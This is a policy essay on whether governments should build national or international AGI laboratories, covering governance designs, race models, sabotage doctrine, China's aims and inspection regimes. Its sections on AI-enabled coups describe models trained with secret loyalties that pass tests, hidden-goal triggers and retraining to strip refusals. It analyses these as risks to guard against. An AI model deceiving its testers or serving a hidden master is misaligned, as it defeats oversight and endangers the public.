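Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. Releasing model weights, deploying a model or changing the basic rules for its behaviour would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. For these decisions the United States would need the support of at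 least five of the other eight founders, so any four could block it.

The design also includes physical protections in case the United States ignores a vote. Half of the computing power would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If engineers can make it work, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless six of the nine agreed.

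These protections are probably weaker than they look. The chips that run a model have to be able to read its weights, and whoever controls the building might be able to copy the weights or disconnect the switch. The switches could also let a hostile country shut down the project by putting enough pressure on its weakest founder.

The timing of renegotiation is a bigger weakness. The allies could tolerate American control of Intelsat because they expected to renegotiate while satellites still mattered. In Forethought's draft treaty, the temporary rules would last until five years after the project built AGI, or until 2045 if that came first. If AGI is as powerful as Forethought expects, the most important decisions will come during those five years, and a promise to share control afterwards may not be worth much.

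### One project or several

Putting a country's most capable AI into one project may also be unwise, even if its board makes good decisions. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that Western governments would "probably" do more harm than good by merging all their leading developers, because the merger would concentrate power, but it emphasises how uncertain this is.

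Competing developers watch one another. If Google's model had a serious hidden fault, researchers at Anthropic would have a commercial reason to find and publicise it. After a merger, no rival would have that motive, and few independent experts would be left. Customers would also lose the choice between developers. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good models fairly soon and fairly cheaply, but a monopoly could keep its best model for itself, which would widen the gap between what the project and everyone else could do.

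A single project would also have closer ties to the government, since a president can pay much more attention to one project than to five. It would gain state support but lose some of its independence, and officials would be less able to judge it impartially.

The case for merging is that it would end the race among Western companies and might make model weights harder to steal. Forethought thinks regulation could curb much of that race, and that a single project would attract more determined spies. It says it could be wrong, for example if governments can protect one project well but not several, or if regulation fails. It also puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control of AI below 10 per cent, so readers who think that chance is high would weigh the risks differently.

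Forethought's later design for an international project is more favourable. It tentatively supports a project with at least a temporary monopoly, on the grounds that a coalition of democracies would restrain any one member and could slow down at dangerous moments. The two papers differ mainly over whether formal checks would survive once the project was powerful. The 2024 paper found none that seemed nearly strong enough, and giving the United States 52 per cent of the vote might not have changed its conclusion.

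### How a laboratory could help someone seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines the worst outcome, in which someone uses AI to seize a country. Today a coup requires the help of soldiers, officials and engineers, many of whom may refuse. AI could remove this obstacle in three ways.

A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could also train a model with a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but served a particular person or group in important situations. Researchers have already built simple models that pursue a hidden goal only when a signal appears. Or a few people could have sole use of a model that was far better than any other model at hacking, designing weapons or planning political strategy.

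Each of these would make the others easier. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the head of a government AGI project gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer to him. He tells them to make every later model secretly loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect this because their own tools are much weaker. The army buys robots that run on these models, which later surround the White House.

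A single project makes this kind of plot harder to catch. If several developers have similar abilities, one can search another's models for hidden loyalties, and an army can buy from more than one of them. If one project is far ahead, only its own models are good enough to do the search, and they may already be compromised.

In 2025 Forethought emphasised that AI was still far from capable enough for this. AI has since come closest in hacking, but armies still consist mostly of people, who can disobey. The danger would grow as governments automated military jobs, and safeguards would be hard to add once a leader relied on their absence.

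### Are private companies any more accountable?

Supporters of a state laboratory can reply that private control is no more accountable. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of OpenAI. A public laboratory would have to answer to auditors, courts and a legislature, while a company mostly writes its own safety policy and can change it. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer got ahead. In the July inquiry, OpenAI could likewise decide what outsiders were allowed to investigate.

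In its paper on AI-enabled coups, Forethought accepts much of this. It considers leaders of AI projects, including those at companies, the people most likely to insert secret loyalties into AI systems, and it warns that a chief executive could demand private use of the strongest model. The danger therefore exists before the state takes over.

But five poorly governed companies can still expose one another, and none of them has an army or a police force. A state monopoly would add control of AI to the powers the government already has. Poor governance is therefore a good reason to supervise companies, and perhaps to create a public laboratory alongside them, but not to merge them into one. A separate laboratory could add checks, because the government's own experts could examine companies' models for hidden loyalties, and the companies could examine the government's. This benefit would disappear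 if the government then restricted its private rivals.

### Safeguards

Forethought recommends that legislators and courts oversee any central project, ideally along with allied governments. Congress paid for the Manhattan Project while knowing almost nothing about it, so the first requirement is that some legislators from each main party have security clearances and can see the work. The intelligence committees that Congress set up in the 1970s have this kind of access to spy agencies' work. Such oversight has limits. In 2014 the CIA's own inspector general found that agency staff had improperly accessed computers that Senate investigators were using to examine the CIA's treatment of prisoners. An AI laboratory with unusually good hacking tools would need even stricter rules about whose computers it could enter.

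Overseers often depend on staff to tell them where to look. American law protects government employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and has extended similar protection to many contractors. An engineer who fears that a model might escape control a year from now could struggle to show that the danger is specific. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She also wants Congress to write internal dissent procedures into law, because nobody has tested whether existing protections cover them.

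Another safeguard would be to train the models to refuse unlawful orders. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd can stop a coup, and AI systems that replace them should be able to do the same. This is easy to specify when an order is plainly illegal. It is harder when, for example, a president declares an emergency, a court rules against it, and both tell the model that the law is on their side. If the model follows its designers' intentions, the designers have too much power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it may accept a clever loophole. Forethought has no complete solution and recommends testing models on a very wide range of strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on them.

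Researchers retrain models all the time, and anyone who can retrain a model might also be able to remove its refusals. Forethought would therefore divide the work of building a model among several teams and have more than one person review all the code. The project should also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code computed from its weights, and store copies in several places. If someone later altered the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match. Versions without safeguards should be available only through a system that logs each use, and the rules must also apply to the director.

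The last protection is to give other people access to the models. Hastings-Woodhouse's Board would not decide this, since it would judge only whether a use was technically safe. Forethought would set different rules for different abilities:

- Help with planning, analysis and strategy should go to the public where possible, and otherwise to all the main political parties, auditors and the laboratory's staff.
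- Hacking ability should go first to the people who defend important computer systems, under supervision, and to others once those systems are secure.
- The ability to do AI research should be available to many employees and to outside auditors, who need it to search for secret loyalties.
- Very few people should be able to use a model to design weapons, and several government bodies should supervise them.

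A government could also limit the laboratory to building and testing a basic model, which several private companies would then adapt and sell. Ordinary users could choose their supplier, and no official would decide who could buy each product. The laboratory would still decide how good a model the companies received. Forethought suggests setting this by law, for example by making a leading project sell rival developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. That would limit the project's lead, but more people would then have to protect copies of a powerful model from theft.

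## Would a state laboratory slow a race or speed it up?

A big lead over rivals is dangerous if the developer wants to seize power, but it also gives a careful developer time to test a model before using it. A developer with close rivals has less time, and may skip precautions for fear that someone else will finish first. A state laboratory that merged a country's AI companies would stop them from racing one another, but other countries might then race harder.

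### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known mathematical treatment of the problem. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

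A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team values that outcome at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with e = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − D. The second team would then have a chance of success just under s − D. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI turns out to be safe, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. So it overtakes only if

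s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake. It therefore chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. The leader's ability to build AI is unchanged, but it can take more precautions because the second team has less to gain from a reckless attempt to overtake.

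The model is useful for comparing policies, but its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, their formula gives an 83 per cent chance of disaster with five teams and 67 per cent with two. Halving enmity among five teams also lowers the risk to 67 per cent, so in the model, making the teams less hostile can help as much as merging most of them.

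A national project might reduce the number of teams and increase hostility at the same time. Suppose that enmity between the United States and China is 0.5, and that merging the American companies raises the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4. The safety level then rises from 0.6 to 0.8. But if the merger alarms China enough to raise enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.5, lower than before the merger despite the bigger lead. If China also starts its own project and cuts the lead back to 0.3, the safety level falls to just under 0.4.

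A merger therefore makes the race safer only if the lead grows proportionally more than enmity does. The earlier estimate that a national project could bring AI forward by up to two years concerns only the lead.

### What the model leaves out

The teams in the model choose their safety levels once, and cannot negotiate with, inspect or sabotage one another. The leader also uses its whole lead for safety, because the model includes no other use for it. A real government might prefer to use its lead to build weapons or get further ahead.

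*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model treats a disaster as equally bad for every team. This assumption is reasonable for human extinction but less so for a smaller accident. A smaller accident would probably do the most damage in the country that caused it, so that country would have an extra reason to be careful.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model, in which the winner gains a large advantage and coming second is harmful. In this model, players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. If one country expects its rival to go ahead anyway, it will suffer any disaster that follows whether or not it holds back, so the size of the disaster gives it no reason to wait. Warning governments about the danger may therefore achieve little unless each also has some reason to think that the other will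 stop.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each unit of precaution reduces capability by one unit. If better research halved that loss, the same reasoning would give a safety level of 2D/e. With a lead (D) of 0.3 and an enmity (e) of 1, safety would rise from 0.3 to 0.6, as it would if enmity had halved. This is a good argument for a laboratory that finds precautions that sacrifice less capability and gives the results away. Such a laboratory would not have to be ahead of anyone.

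### Would a national project provoke rivals?

When the US-China commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, the physicist Max Tegmark replied that "an AGI race is a suicide race". Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he argues that an AI better than people at solving problems in general would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself very quickly. He says nobody knows how to control such a system, so the country that won the race would lose control of what it had built. He would rather the United States built "Tool AI" for industry, medicine and defence.

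Tegmark overstates the agreement among experts, who are divided over how hard such a system would be to control. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a more careful argument that takes no position on the difficulty of control. They assume, as supporters of a race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They then ask what a rival government would do.

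If China's leaders thought an American project was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they would have a reason to attack it before it succeeded. Chinese strategists write about "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other, and an American superintelligence would end that. Better security wouldn't solve the problem, because China would have a stronger reason to use force if its spies couldn't get into the project and help it keep up by copying.

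Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved extremely fast, because other countries would otherwise have time to catch up. But such fast improvement would leave the builders little time to learn how to control the AI. Even a project that avoided both war and loss of control would give a few people enormous power at home.

This is a strong objection to the project Aschenbrenner describes, because he wants it to win military superiority. It is much weaker against a European laboratory that hopes to be a respectable third, or a public AI service for mathematicians, because no one would start a war over either.

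### Prisoners or partners?

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race.

In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their explanation.) Let p be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is more than one in nine, so a country could reasonably hold back even if it thought the other would probably race.

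The result depends heavily on the 2 points assigned to winning alone. If winning alone were worth 12 points, racing would always be better, and the countries would face a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because a "winner" would still face war, loss of control and the end of democracy. Aschenbrenner would choose a much higher one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that supporters of racing exaggerate the prize and that one country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to do the same.

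Katzke and Futerman's other example shows how restraint could still fail. In it, American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. They regard Chinese dominance as no better than a worldwide catastrophe, so building one looks safer to them, although it also endangers everyone else.

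### Would anyone attack the laboratory?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage any project that came close to giving one country a monopoly on power. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning organisation, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time and left a few months later to lead Meta's superintelligence laboratory.

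They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin by spying on the project, and could then secretly spoil the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could launch open cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the data centre, although they think bombing would probably be unnecessary. Each country would know that the others could do this, so none would try for a monopoly.

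Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be an easy target. They picture a compound in the desert, visible to satellites and staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. The government could bury the computers, but an underground site would take three to five times as long to build, and saboteurs could interfere with the construction. They also fear that officials afraid of losing an AI race might accept a chance of disaster above 10 per cent. Before the first atomic test, Arthur Compton would tolerate only a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

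The theory has several weaknesses. A government has to know that a rival is close to a breakthrough before it can intervene, and progress in AI is much harder to measure than a stock of missiles. Cyberattacks may also do too little damage. Engineers save copies of a model's weights throughout training, so an attack that only stopped the computers might set the project back just a few days. Quietly corrupting the training data could do more harm, but the attacker might never find out whether it had worked.

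Bombing would be more effective but far more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, even though China had no bomb until 1964. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both do.

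Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) weigh these arguments, as they stood in October 2026, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find it hard to imagine either country starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, the first country to build a superintelligence might not get a decisive advantage, and others would have less reason to race or to attack.

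But Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Spying and quiet sabotage seem likely, but an open attack on a laboratory seems unlikely, at least until someone is clearly about to succeed. The most common response to a national project would probably be a competing project. Even Japan's open, civilian institute helped foreign officials get money for their own programmes in the 1980s.

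Hendrycks and colleagues' argument also applies to private companies. If OpenAI were about to build a superintelligence, China would have the same reason to stop it as it would to stop the American government. A state laboratory would be more provocative mainly because its government would own the result and its founders might have announced that they meant to win the race.

### Is China racing?

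Many American proposals assume that China is already trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues think this is far from clear, since Chinese officials do not obviously talk or act in public as if this were their goal. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American organisations and companies created and spread almost all of this story. They also doubt that the US government has consistently behaved as if it were in a race, because it has repeatedly relaxed its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 to China with conditions.

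China's published policy focuses mostly on using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through industry, science and public services. The plan's target is to have smart devices and AI agents in use across more than 70 per cent of key areas by 2027. After the success of DeepSeek's models early in 2025, Chinese companies hurried to add them to products ranging from the messaging service WeChat to air conditioners.

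President Xi Jinping has praised, in general terms, the spirit of "two bombs, one satellite", the national effort that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. But there is no public sign that China has pooled its chips and researchers in one project to build AGI. BIGAI, China's state institute for general AI, works on virtual children rather than the largest language models.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long described AGI as his goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company was aiming for superintelligence. A secret government project is also possible, but it would need huge numbers of advanced chips, which China has struggled to obtain.

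Chinese leaders have also called for international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and he has said that AI development needs red lines. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These statements are fairly weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead, because a trailing country has an interest in slowing the leader down. They do suggest that the US government could test China's willingness to negotiate before founding a laboratory to beat China.

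If Rendall and colleagues are right, such a laboratory could start the race its founders thought they were joining. China might feel it had to respond even if it had never planned a project of its own.

### The case for a project that could slow down

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead could make the United States safer, because it would leave time for safety tests. According to Rendall and colleagues, he also wants to use the lead to negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. Forethought describes the paradox that speeding up now may let the United States go more slowly later. The race model gives this idea some support, since a bigger lead allows more precautions.

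Having a single state laboratory might also make a promise to stop more credible. A rival government would have to trust only the president and whoever could overrule him, rather than five competing companies.

But Forethought lists reasons why this might not work. China could speed up or slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. The laboratory might also find it harder to stop at the crucial moment. If the president had justified its cost by warning about China, a pause would look like surrender, even if the lead was large. Forethought could not tell whether merging the Western projects would increase or decrease racing with China.

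Rendall and colleagues are more sceptical. They say Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to wait while the United States builds a superintelligence, and then either accept American terms or lose a conflict without doing more harm than the United States could bear. The plan also requires an American government that cares whether a superintelligence would be safe, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about this.

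A government also has less drastic ways to make a credible promise to pause than owning a laboratory. For example, a law could let it stop dangerous training runs, much as the Fable 5 directive stopped the use of a finished model.

A joint project of several countries might alarm rivals less if they could share in the benefits. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the version of its Intelsat plan written for general readers, countries outside the project would receive a share of the profits and could buy access to some of its models, as long as they did not race or attack it. China could join as an ordinary member. In return, members would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations outside the project unless the project approved them. That limit is only about twice what xAI's Grok 4 needed. The ban would give the project what Forethought calls "breathing space", and it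 thinks even a few months' pause at the right time could be hugely valuable.

The proposal's author has since become more hesitant about it. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software would speed up progress only moderately, and that companies would make their models safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Both would make an unusual international monopoly less necessary.

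The order in which countries join also matters. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, and then absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. This order would let the allies learn before they spent too much, but China would see them gather all their AI work into one project without knowing what they would eventually offer China. Earlier talks with China, even on a narrow topic such as reporting accidents, might keep hostility from rising while the project grew.

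Countries could start sharing safety research before any of this. Rendall and colleagues propose first inviting Chinese experts to existing international meetings on AI safety. A laboratory could help by making precautions less burdensome, but under pressure from the race, it might keep secret any method that also made its models more capable.

### A laboratory or an inspection agency?

A joint laboratory cannot by itself slow anyone else down. OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training models, and the new laboratory would be one more competitor. If it were well behind, it would make little difference in the race model, where the leader worries only about the team in second place. If it caught up with the leaders, it could make the race more dangerous by narrowing the gap.

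To end the race, the laboratory's members would have to limit everyone else's work and send inspectors to check compliance. But once governments had agreed to limits and inspections, those would slow the race even without a laboratory. An inspection agency also seems easier to create, because it would not have to merge companies whose leaders distrust one another, buy hundreds of thousands of chips or outbid Meta for engineers.

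The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations to weapons. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, examines where the IAEA and the similar agency for chemical weapons fell short in Iran, Syria and Russia. Iran kept its enrichment plant at Natanz secret until an exile group exposed it in 2002. Syria promised to give up its chemical weapons in 2013, but inspectors later concluded that its air force had kept using them. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017, and the following year someone used a Russian-developed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Inspectors did useful work in all three countries, but they could not easily find what a government was determined to hide, or force it to change.

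Even imperfect inspections could slow an AI race. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American officials build a superintelligence, despite a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, because they see a 20 per cent chance that China will build one otherwise. If inspections cut that chance to 5 per cent, holding back would become the safer choice.

Inspectors would need to see enough to reassure one side without exposing the other's secrets. Katzke and Futerman point out that this is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on the weapon. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, partly because satellites could see its enormous data centres.

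That argument was more convincing in 2024. The biggest data centres now run models for millions of customers as well as training new ones, and satellite images cannot show which they are doing. Katzke and Futerman accept that checking would become harder if developers spread training over many sites or found ways to use fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An inspection system might therefore delay the problem by several years rather than solve it permanently.

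Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do some of the inspecting. An AI could read a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory was building something forbidden, whereas a human inspector might remember a trade secret. Both sides would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the AI, which may be as hard as trusting each other.

Openness could also make a race worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they know how capable everyone is. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster when neither team knows either side's capability and 67 per cent when both teams know both. But they note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. An agency might deal with this by reporting whether a country had broken the limits but not how close it was to the leader.

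American officials had a similar debate about nuclear energy in 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which J. Robert Oppenheimer helped write, argued that inspection alone would fail because making fuel for a power station is so much like making it for a bomb. It proposed leaving safer work to individual countries and creating an international authority to own uranium mines and do all the dangerous work, so that anyone else found doing it would clearly be breaking the rules. The United States presented a tougher version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations that June. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working.

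The report's reasoning is the best argument for a joint AI laboratory. If inspectors can't tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one, it may be easier to let only one institution do large runs. The plan's failure shows how hard it is to get a rival to agree while one country is ahead.

Belfield would combine the two. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* summarises an earlier version of his plan, in which only countries that accepted checks on how they used their computing power could import large numbers of AI chips, and a joint laboratory would train the frontier models. The threat of losing chips would give the inspectors more power than the IAEA has, but that threat would weaken as China learned to make better chips.

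### Restricting only the most dangerous work

Governments might accept narrower limits more readily. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes giving an international project a monopoly only over training runs that are both very large and meant to produce an especially dangerous AI, such as one that could automate AI research, design chips or help make new pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes.

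Forethought is most concerned about automated AI research because it could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months. Without such automation, a country that was slightly behind would have less to fear, and so less reason to cut corners. Countries outside the project would also get most of the benefits of AI, so they would have more to lose from a confrontation. Forethought would use grants, prizes and guaranteed purchases to encourage AI that helps people forecast events or find agreements. The United States would benefit if China had such systems too.

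Enforcement looks possible at first because only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs. The project could test models during training or place its own supervisors inside the companies. Companies could also make plenty of money without breaking the rules, and managers who broke them might go to prison.

Deciding which models to forbid would be much harder. A model that can finish a long programming job for a bank can probably do the same for an AI laboratory, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI. A rule strict enough to prevent the work that Forethought most wants to stop would therefore also ban one of the industry's most valuable products. Forethought replies that fraud is illegal even though no law can describe every kind of fraud. But a fraudster acts differently from an honest banker, whereas the same programming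 ability has both permitted and forbidden uses. Forethought also recognises that someone might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden work.

Restricting how developers use their models may be easier. In September 2026 a group of heads of state called for control of frontier AI models, and Tegmark's institute responded by urging pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. A rule could limit how much of its research a developer hands over to AI agents and still let banks and hospitals use the same agents. Supervisors stationed at the company could check its records of which agents ran which experiments. The United States and China would each have to let such supervisors into their leading companies, and neither has yet agreed to.

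A government could also prepare to negotiate without committing to a laboratory. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a plan in which the United States would pause frontier development for one month once AI crossed agreed thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties during the pause. CERN's founders needed more than a year to agree on a convention for a laboratory with no military use, so governments would have to settle most of the treaty text before the month began.
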